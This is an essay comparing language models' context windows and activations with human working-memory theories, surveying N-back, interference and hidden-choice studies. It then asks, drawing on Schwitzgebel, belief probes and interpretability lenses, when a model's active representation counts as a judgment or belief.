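Baddeley's theory suggests that the counterpart of working memory in a language model is the context window, a temporary store, separate from the weights, whose contents other parts of the model work on. Cowan's theory suggests the activations instead, since a forward pass briefly activates a small part of what the weights store. The match with Cowan's theory is imperfect because the context can contain information that the weights don't. If a user announces that Australia's capital has moved to Melbourne, the model has to retrieve this from the key-value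 cache, so the cache would have to count as part of long-term memory in Cowan's terms.

*The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists five features common to the main theories of working memory: limited capacity, storage combined with processing, a central role for attention, rapid forgetting of unattended information, and help or interference from long-term memory. The context window on its own seems to lack two of these, since it can hold more than a hundred thousand tokens and keeps the ones that receive no attention. If language models still have human-like limits, those limits must come from how they use the context rather than how much of it they can store.

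### The N-back task

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task. A person sees a series of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "b, m, b" is a match. The last letter of "b, m, d, b" is a lure, a letter that appeared recently but doesn't match because it was three places earlier instead of two. People do much worse as N grows, and they wrongly answer "match" most often on lures.

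*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the task and found that its performance dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back. The study concluded that the model had a capacity limit of about three, similar to people's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) showed that a model can also score low because it is doing the wrong task. They asked models to name the earlier letter as well as judge the match. In the 2-back task, Llama 3.1 8B named the right letter only 14 per cent of the time. The weakest model they analysed, Qwen 1.5 14B, kept doing 1-back, comparing each letter with the one just before it. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. If a person made such systematic mistakes, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions. The best model, Llama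 3.1 70B, still named the right letter 57 per cent of the time at 10-back, and 72 per cent after seeing worked examples of the easier versions.

Some models understand the task and still get worse as N grows. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. He measured how well they told matches from non-matches with a standard statistic,

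$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of matches that the model calls matches, $F$ is the share of non-matches that it calls matches, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with $H=84$ per cent and $F=16$ per cent has a $d'$ of about 2, and a model that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The median fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures that were one place off, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches. Gong checked for the drift that Hu and Lewis had found, and it could explain few of these results.

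There are two plausible explanations. Attention might not be precise enough to separate neighbouring positions, so some of it goes to the letter next to the right one. Or it might go to the right letter, but information about other letters interferes with the decision. To distinguish between these, Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task and looked at where they attended when the model made a mistake.

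When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in 16 per cent of misses at 2-back, 7 per cent at 3-back and 8 per cent at 4-back. In roughly half of the misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In about a third, their output favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

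When a model wrongly accepted a lure as a match, however, the heads gave more attention to a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, than to the target in more than 90 per cent of cases. Gong explains that these heads attend to the current letter wherever it appeared before. To reject a lure, the model also has to use the distance. A probe could read this information from the activations almost perfectly. Given a random match and a random 2-back lure, the probe ranked the match higher nearly every time, while the model's own preference did so only 63 per cent of the time. Even when a model accepted a 2-back lure, the probe typically classified it correctly in 95 per cent of cases.

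Gong concludes that models can locate the items but fail to read them out. The evidence for this is strong when models miss a match. With lures, "locate" overstates what the model does, since most of its attention goes to the wrong letter, but it has computed what it would need to correct the mistake.

His interventions support the same conclusion. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about the letter at each earlier position, except the target's, raised it by 0.60. Removing a random part of the activations of the same size had no effect. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, removing the letter information raised $d'$ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided score at 2-back. This is good evidence about the cause, but it isn't a practical remedy because the researcher has to know the target in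 advance.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that models mix several remembered items and must suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. They also trained a transformer with only two layers to do such recall tasks perfectly. The interference is therefore not inherent in the transformer architecture, although ordinary training seems to leave models with it.

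These results make it harder to equate working memory with the activations. On Cowan's theory, a person can use what is in the focus of attention. Gong's models encoded the lure's distance in their activations but made little use of it, so at most some of a model's activations can correspond to the focus.

They also count against a third proposal, which treats working memory as a limited budget of attention. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers this as an analogy for designing systems, not as a claim about how transformers work. In its pilot study, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention rose from 4.44 to 5.04 as arithmetic problems got harder. But a wider spread doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, and concentrating attention hardly helped in the N-back task.

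### Models that remember more than people

Gong's models are small by current standards. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the models scored close to the maximum on every task, including 1-back to 3-back. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20.

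Even Llama 3 8B did this well, although Hu and Lewis had found that its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, could hardly do 2-back. The way researchers present the task probably explains much of the difference, which is a reason not to treat any N-back score as a measure of a model's capacity.

Wang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for human students, so they tried to make the models forget. Telling a model to imitate a participant in a psychology experiment had no effect on its digit span. Adding a reminder that people have limited memories helped with a few models. A program that restricted what the model could consult worked better. The model read the material once, saved at most four labelled notes, and then had to answer from the notes alone.

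Similarity between models and people was measured as one minus the area between their cumulative score distributions. If every person scored 0.35 on a task and every model scored 1, the similarity would be 0.35. On digit span, the four-note limit raised the similarity by up to 0.61. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, the limit made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because each note could contain a free-form summary and four good summaries can cover most of a passage. Models that matched people's scores didn't always forget in the same way as people.

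The need to impose a limit from outside is strong evidence that the context window has nothing like Cowan's four-item capacity. This doesn't mean models are better than people at every working-memory task. In *M³Eval* (2026), which used an N-back task with video, many models scored only slightly above chance, and GPT-5.4 did best. People got worse as N increased but the models didn't. The models got much worse when the videos contained more kinds of scenes or actions to keep apart. *M³Eval* suggests that people gradually forget older items, whereas models keep everything about equally accessible and have trouble ignoring what they don't need.

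### Old values and new ones

A store that keeps everything should cause trouble when information changes. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of interference. In proactive interference, old information makes newer information harder to recall, as when someone who has moved house gives their previous address. Retroactive interference occurs when new information makes older information harder to recall.

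Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference by giving models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: Basquiat". The stream updated each of 46 categories between 3 and 400 times, in random order, and the model had to give the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right category. The effect remained when the length of the text was held constant.

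People suffer from proactive interference too, but Wang and Sun cite evidence that it levels off, because people can detach an old association before forming a new one. A transformer has no such step, so the keys and values for "Pollock" stay in the cache, and the query that retrieves "Basquiat" is likely to match "Pollock" as well. Wang and Sun marked most of the earlier updates as outdated and told the models to ignore them, but this helped only a little.

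Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference in 39 models. They adapted a classic experiment in which people learn to pair a cue with one word and later with another. The models again read a list that gave each category a series of values. After the same list, a model had to give either the first value of each category (a test of retroactive interference) or the last (a test of proactive interference).

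| Values per category | Average accuracy on the first value | Average accuracy on the last value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Over the full range of list lengths, all 39 models did better on first values than on last ones. Their most common mistake when asked for the first value was to give none, while for the last it was to give an earlier value from the same category. In both cases, they made up a value in less than 1 per cent of their errors.

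Chattaraj and Raj describe this as the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which new material disrupts old material more than old material disrupts new. They tested no people but took the comparison from the psychological literature, and they acknowledge that the direction found there depends on the experiment. Their longest lists contained $46\times 300=13{,}800$ pairs, too many to ask a person to learn in one sitting. With three values per category, the models were right about 94 per cent of the time on either question. The risk of error is therefore much lower for a user who changes their mind twice about a hotel booking than for a hospital that logs hundreds of blood-pressure readings.

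In the N-back experiments of Xiong and colleagues, models were biased towards recent items, so they do not always favour whatever came first.

The difference between recall of first and last values varied widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model's accuracy across list lengths, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 186 for first values and 22 for last ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling last ones. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the weakness comes from how attention selects among competing entries. If so, Claude's scores show that a model can largely overcome this weakness.

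### Thinking of a number

In all these tests, the information the model needs is somewhere in the context. A person's working memory can also hold something they have never said or written down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this by asking them to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply confirming that the model had thought of one, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate runs they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 runs for each number.

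If a model has picked a number $x$ before it sees the question, and answers honestly, it says "yes" to $i$ only when $x=i$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Pr(x=i)=1$$

The pick can differ from run to run. A person who picked 7 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half would say "yes" to each of those numbers half the time, and the "yes" rates would still add up to 1.

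Of the 17 models, 11 had totals of 0.05 or less, so they denied nearly every number. Three others had totals of 0.205, 0.465 and 0.64. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) came within 0.2 of 1. The newest models in the set were from April 2025.

A model that answered "yes" at random one time in ten would also have a total of 1, so a total close to 1 does not prove that a model picked a number. When Huang and colleagues varied the range for GPT-4o, its apparent success disappeared.

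| Range | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 |

The architecture explains part of this. The same text gives the same cache in every run, so a choice that varies between runs can't be hidden there. The model could still have a fixed choice and work it out again whenever it needed it. GPT-4o came close to this when the researchers made its output less random, saying "yes" to 7 in about 90 per cent of runs, with a total of 0.985. The test can't distinguish a fixed choice of 7 from a habit of agreeing when someone guesses 7.

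Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of games, and GPT-4o mini in every game. They blame the models' lack of a lasting hidden choice of object. But when they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, and gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games, so most of its failures must have had some other cause.

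### What private notes change

Hangman, in which a host thinks of a word and a player guesses letters, poses the same problem in a more natural form. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) makes a language model the host, and starts with a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot host the game properly.

Suppose the board shows "ca_" and the player guesses "t". If the secret word is "cat", the host has to fill in the letter, and if it is "car", the host has to say that there is no "t". The public conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that relies only on it has the same probabilities for its reply, and these cannot be right for both words. The proof assumes that the host might have either word in mind, so it doesn't rule out a host that always chooses "cat", which can behave consistently without remembering anything.

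To find out what models actually do, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the board, including the word it had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed that word and no other. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and method, with these results for Hangman:

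| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, updated by a fixed procedure | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The last two rows are for notes that the model rewrote in full at each update. These usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the model's complete reasoning. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of earlier conversations, did no better than the public conversation alone because nobody had said the word.

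Reasoning models often choose a word in their private reasoning, but the chat interfaces that Baldelli and colleagues describe discard this reasoning, the only record of the choice, after each reply. Baldelli and colleagues documented the failure in ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, Gemini running Gemini 3, and Claude running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Notes were not enough for every task. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. Qwen3 32B passed only 18 per cent of the time with a fixed note-taking procedure and 16 per cent with all its reasoning, largely because it tended to reveal the diagnosis.

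A private note is text in the context that the user doesn't see but the model reads through attention, like everything else there. The Hangman results therefore support the comparison between context and working memory. But a person can keep a word in mind silently, whereas these models had to write it down and have the software put it back in the context.

### Is the context a passive buffer?

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) objects to comparing the context window to working memory. It defines working memory as a limited-capacity mechanism that selects, maintains and transforms the information a task requires. It describes the standard context window as mainly a "passive, read-only buffer" and says the model has no explicit way to manage its contents.

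This compares one part of a model with a whole human system. In Baldelli and colleagues' games, the model successfully used notes that were also passive. Baddeley's phonological loop doesn't select information either; the central executive does. To compare like with like, we should ask whether the model and its context together select and update information.

Language models select information from their context, since every attention head computes a new distribution of attention for every token. Xiong and colleagues found that successful recall also depends on suppressing irrelevant items, which would be unexpected in a passive system. The selection is hard to control, though. Marking old values as outdated hardly helped the models that Wang and Sun tested to ignore them.

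The objection has more force for updating, because a model can't revise an entry already in its cache. A reasoning model can get around this by writing, as the Qwen models did when they wrote a new total of coin tosses before answering. This combines storage with processing, as working memory does, and is somewhat like repeating a phone number to keep it in mind.

A number trick in the study by Huang and colleagues shows how much writing can help. The model had to think of four numbers, duplicate the list, and then move, set aside and remove numbers as instructed. At the end, the one number left should equal the one it had set aside. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26 per cent of trials and most models in less than 7 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150. It may not have kept any numbers in mind during the trick, since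 it could have invented four when the final question arrived and then carried out every step in writing. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, and we would probably say the same of a person who needed a pencil to do the trick.

However, writing a new note in the context doesn't remove the old one. On Chattaraj and Raj's test, o1 was the best of the 39 models at recalling first values but ranked 35th at recalling the latest values, despite its long reasoning.

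A model needs the software around it to remove or hide old text. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, calls the context window the agent's working memory and argues that someone has to curate it. The simplest method is to delete the oldest text when space runs out, but this can remove an instruction that still applies, such as a user's opening request not to send any emails. *MoE-Context* (2026) proposes a quick check before each step to decide which messages and files the model needs in full. The software replaces the rest with one-line notes, and the model can retrieve the full text later. This is closer to Cowan's theory, in which a small focus of attention is selected from a much larger memory, than to Baddeley's.

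In such systems, the surrounding program performs some of the central executive's functions, and the Hangman results suggest that this can make a large difference. Qwen3 32B stayed consistent in 12 per cent of games when it controlled the timing of updates to its notes, and in 92 per cent when a fixed procedure managed the updates. The other three models also did better with the fixed procedure, by 22 to 26 percentage points. All four are open-weight models from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

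## When an active representation counts as a judgment

To judge a claim is to take it to be true, and one can suppose, quote or deny a claim without doing that. For example, a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the activations at the end of her question carry information about Melbourne. She might have told the model earlier that the capital had moved there, or she might have written "suppose the capital were Melbourne", "my uncle thinks the capital is Melbourne" or "the capital isn't Melbourne". A representation of Melbourne could be active in all four cases, but we would be tempted to say that the model judges Melbourne to be the capital only in the first.

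Models may not mark such differences on the information itself. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that three models with about 7 to 14 billion weights use the same slot in their activations for what is really the case and for what some agent believes. A separate mechanism, the "router", selects whichever one the question asks about. Moving a value from belief to reality, or the other way round, shifted the model's answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the moved value. If this is right, someone who reads "Melbourne" in the slot would also have to read the router to tell whether the model takes Melbourne to be the capital or only attributes that belief to the uncle. These experiments concerned beliefs that a model attributes to someone else, and supposition may work differently.

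### Judging without believing

Schwitzgebel argues that there are no occurrent beliefs, only occurrent judgments. He first notes that we can say Corina is running or Armando is guessing, but we don't say Armando "is believing" that New York City may not exist in 200 years. He thinks this grammatical difference reflects a real one. Corina stops running when her workout ends, although she is still a runner, whereas Armando goes on believing this about New York when he thinks about something else.

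Schwitzgebel objects to using "occurrent belief" as a technical term for judgment, because it implies that anyone who judges that something is true also believes it. A person can make the judgment without having the broad set of dispositions that belief requires. Similarly, we don't call the breaking of a vase "occurrent fragility", because things that aren't fragile sometimes break too.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, a good comment from one of them surprises her more than it should, and her bias affects her grading. Some philosophers say she believes the races are equally intelligent, some say she doesn't, and some say she believes both that they are and that they aren't. Schwitzgebel thinks her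 case is in between, so neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. An accurate description lists the ways she acts like someone who believes it and the ways she doesn't.

Another proposal is that Juliet switches between two beliefs as her reactions change. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. The same question arises for a model that answers "Melbourne" when asked about capitals and then spends an hour on a spreadsheet. If its belief exists only while it is answering, we can't say what it believes about capitals during that hour.

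Ben, another of his examples, is closer to our case because he has simply received some news. He reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and realises that he needs another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge anyway. He also forgets to leave earlier, and doesn't notice that the new route would take him past the dry cleaner's. A model that says "Melbourne" when asked for Australia's capital, but sends a new ambassador to Canberra, has the same problem, because the news has changed one disposition and left related ones as they were.

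Schwitzgebel also considers beliefs that last only a moment. In his example, he is introduced at a party to Jerry, whose name he will forget within a minute, and says "Nice to meet you, Jerry!" Part of believing at that moment that the man's name is Jerry would be a readiness to give the right name if someone asked him in the hotel lobby. He would give it if we imagine that the name is still prominent in his mind there, but not if we imagine that his mind has returned to normal. He suspects that there is no definite fact about whether he believes it, and that the best description depends on why we want to know.

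For a language model, we can say exactly what we are holding fixed when we describe its dispositions. With the announcement in its context, the model may be disposed to answer "Melbourne", to send ambassadors there and to correct a user who writes "Canberra". In a new conversation it has none of these dispositions. We would look at its dispositions with the announcement in place if we were worried that a user had misled it, and at those in a new conversation if we wanted to know what it had learned.

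### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

To tell a judgment from a mere thought, we could look for an internal mark that a model puts on claims it takes to be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that such a mark should meet before we call it belief-like.

The first condition is accuracy. The mark should be right about most of the questions we expect the model to get right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. This condition applies to the mark across many sentences, so a model could still have a false belief about Melbourne.

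Accuracy alone is too weak a test, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. For example, most well-established facts are also easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It fell this far even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth.

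Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If a probe gives "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra is not the capital" a probability of 0.8, the probabilities add up to 1.7 instead of 1, and it is hard to say what the model believes. The mark should also persist when a sentence is reworded and extend to combinations such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is larger".

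Uniformity requires the same method of reading the mark to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could use the mark to find out what it believes about a new subject. They also cite some weak evidence against uniformity. The direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negated statements.

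The last condition is that the model has to use the mark to work out what to output. In one illustration, a model advises someone who is leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. A researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test all four conditions on the vectors that run through the layers and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single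 heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism.

The result on use matters most here, because a probe can be accurate about information that the model doesn't use. The moderate coherence is more worrying, because a failure of coherence revealed the problem with the earlier probes. The result on uniformity is also weaker than it may sound, because training a probe on many subjects at once can find a direction that works for all of them even if the model has a better one for each.

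These conditions bear more directly on judgment than on standing belief, because a researcher reads the mark while the model is processing a sentence, and the model may not have reached its verdict until it read that sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how such verdicts should relate over time. They note that a model can temporarily update its beliefs from context, and that it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to stay stable when new information arrives.

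A mark could also satisfy all four conditions and still mean something like "true according to the text so far". In prompts that contain no false claims, this is equivalent to "true", so measuring accuracy can't rule it out either. To separate the two, a researcher would need contexts like the announcement about Melbourne, or stories in which Melbourne is the capital. The results could depend heavily on how such prompts are worded. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' representations of their own and other agents' beliefs were brittle when the prompt varied, although editing the activations could correct some of the models' wrong inferences about what others think.

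### What a model could put into words

People can usually say what they have just judged. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words. The title refers to global workspace theory. According to that theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether anything in a model does the workspace's job, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

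They used the Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues also used to find "Texas" in Gemma. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones, and the lens averages this effect:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \operatorname{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

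The average covers all tokens $t$ and all tokens $t'$ from $t$ onwards, in a thousand prompts. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and "norm" rescales the vector first. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Averaging across prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from an effect specific to one prompt. Suppose moving the activations in one direction raises the score for "Canberra" by 4 in one prompt and lowers it by 4 in another. The average is zero, so that direction has no effect on the lens's score for "Canberra". If moving in a different direction raises the score by 1 in both prompts, the average is 1, and the lens includes that effect.

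Each word in the vocabulary thus gets its own direction at each layer. "J-space" is Gurnee and colleagues' term for the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations at any layer. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To check that the J-space governs what the model reports, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then divided a fuller representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the part outside. Swapping the inside part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent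 for the outside part. That 5 per cent fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the answer matching the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A single swap could also change several answers. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. This worked less well for other concepts. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

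The main difference between the J-space and the rest of a model's activity is that some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, so its presence didn't show whether the model was relying on it.

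After the swap, the model is in a position rather like Juliet's. Its reports and inferences fit French, but its behaviour when it isn't asked about the language fits Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues caused this split, so it doesn't show how often such splits occur without intervention. It does show that a model's report can conflict with its other behaviour, and that a judgment found through the J-space needn't influence everything the model does.

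### Active, reportable or accepted

If "occurrent" means merely active, a model's occurrent states include many that nobody would call thoughts. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no number appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke its lines.

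It therefore seems better to reserve "occurrent" for information the model can report and use in flexible reasoning. This matches how philosophers describe occurrent belief, as a thought at the front of the mind, and it excludes most of what a forward pass computes.

The standard raises a difficulty for our simplest example. Gurnee and colleagues list the recall of a single fact among the tasks that can proceed without the J-space. A model that completes "The capital of Australia is" may therefore produce "Canberra" much as it produces a line break, without first judging that Canberra is the capital. But in the experiment with France, changing the country in the J-space changed which capital the model recalled. Both results can be right if recall uses a country in the J-space when there is one but doesn't need it.

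A representation can also be available to the model without being a judgment. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon" in the middle of the word "crookedly". The model could presumably have reported these fruits, but there was no claim about fruit for it to accept. The instruction was in the context, so this task is easier than keeping a freely chosen number in mind. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made the concept appear in the lens more often than not mentioning it did, though less often than telling the model to think about it. A user who writes "forget about Melbourne" may therefore make Melbourne more available.

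The same experiment included a case closer to judgment. When told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, the model had "nine" and later "seven" in its activations, along with "answer". The lens lists single tokens and doesn't show how they fit together, so its output doesn't establish that the model arrived at a result, though that is a natural description. For example, "Melbourne", "capital" and "Australia" would appear together whether the model was affirming, denying or imagining that Melbourne is the capital.

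The J-space is also partly dispositional, because Gurnee and colleagues define it by what an activation would tend to make the model say later. This disposition lasts only as long as the activation or its trace in the cache. Schwitzgebel's readiness to call a man Jerry is similar. A disposition to speak may also shape silent reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in similar situations where nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding words from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

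Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, welcomed the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) but asked for evidence of "ignition". In people, a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, and brain activity changes abruptly when it does. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the model. Given ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space soon represented only one of the possibilities. To judge is also to settle on one answer. Canberra and Melbourne are therefore a natural pair to test, because a model that has accepted the news should settle on Melbourne.

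Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was too many for a human-like workspace. The later analyses suggest that many of these tokens are aspects of the same idea, and that about six distinct ideas are present across the layers.

### Three readings of "Melbourne"

Suppose that the model, having read the announcement, answers "Melbourne". It may have judged that Melbourne is now the capital. It may instead have kept its belief in Canberra, with the text in its context overriding that belief in the answer. Or it may be going along with the user, as people do when they play a game or reason for the sake of argument. The readings predict different things:

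| Reading | Inference | Probes | After someone deletes the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judgment | The model reasons from Melbourne in any task where the capital matters | "The capital is Melbourne" reads as true and "The capital is Canberra" as false | "Canberra" |
| Override | Direct answers follow the user, but less direct inferences may still rely on Canberra | "The capital is Canberra" still reads as true, or Canberra remains strongly represented | "Canberra" |
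| Supposition | The model reasons from Melbourne until the game is over or something real depends on the answer | The activations also mark the claim as hypothetical | "Canberra" |

The last column doesn't help us choose between the readings, which differ only in why the model goes back to "Canberra". If the model had made a judgment, the judgment lapsed along with the text that supported it. If its belief had been overridden, it held that belief all along, and if it was only supposing, the supposition ended.

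A more useful test keeps the announcement but changes what the answer is for. For example, the user might ask the model to book a flight for a real meeting with a government minister. The model should choose Melbourne if it has changed its mind, and Canberra if it is only playing along. A model with an overridden belief could choose either, depending on how strongly the booking task brings back what it learned in training. The override reading is therefore hard to refute from behaviour alone, which is a good reason to look inside the model.

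### When the context contradicts the weights

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues examined the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, as they answered questions whose prompts included a false claim about the answer. A typical prompt stated that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital of France. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim.

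They measured how strongly each answer was represented during the reasoning. To do this, they took an activation vector, inserted it in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation named Paris, the vector counted as encoding Paris. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of vectors that encode it. If 50 of 200 vectors encode Paris and 90 encode New York, the scores are 0.25 and 0.45, and the difference, Paris minus New York, is −0.20. A positive difference means that the answer from training is stronger. These were the median differences for factual questions:

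| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
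| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning New York lowered the difference by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama, while asserting that it was the capital lowered it by 0.80 and 0.40. The activations therefore reflect more than which words are in the prompt, as we would expect if the model is forming a judgment about a claim.

The effect of the source supports the same conclusion. A source's reliability should matter to someone deciding whether to believe a claim, but not to someone only supposing it is true. Both models gave the false answer more weight when it came from a source like *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than from an anonymous Reddit post, although the difference in Llama was only 0.07.

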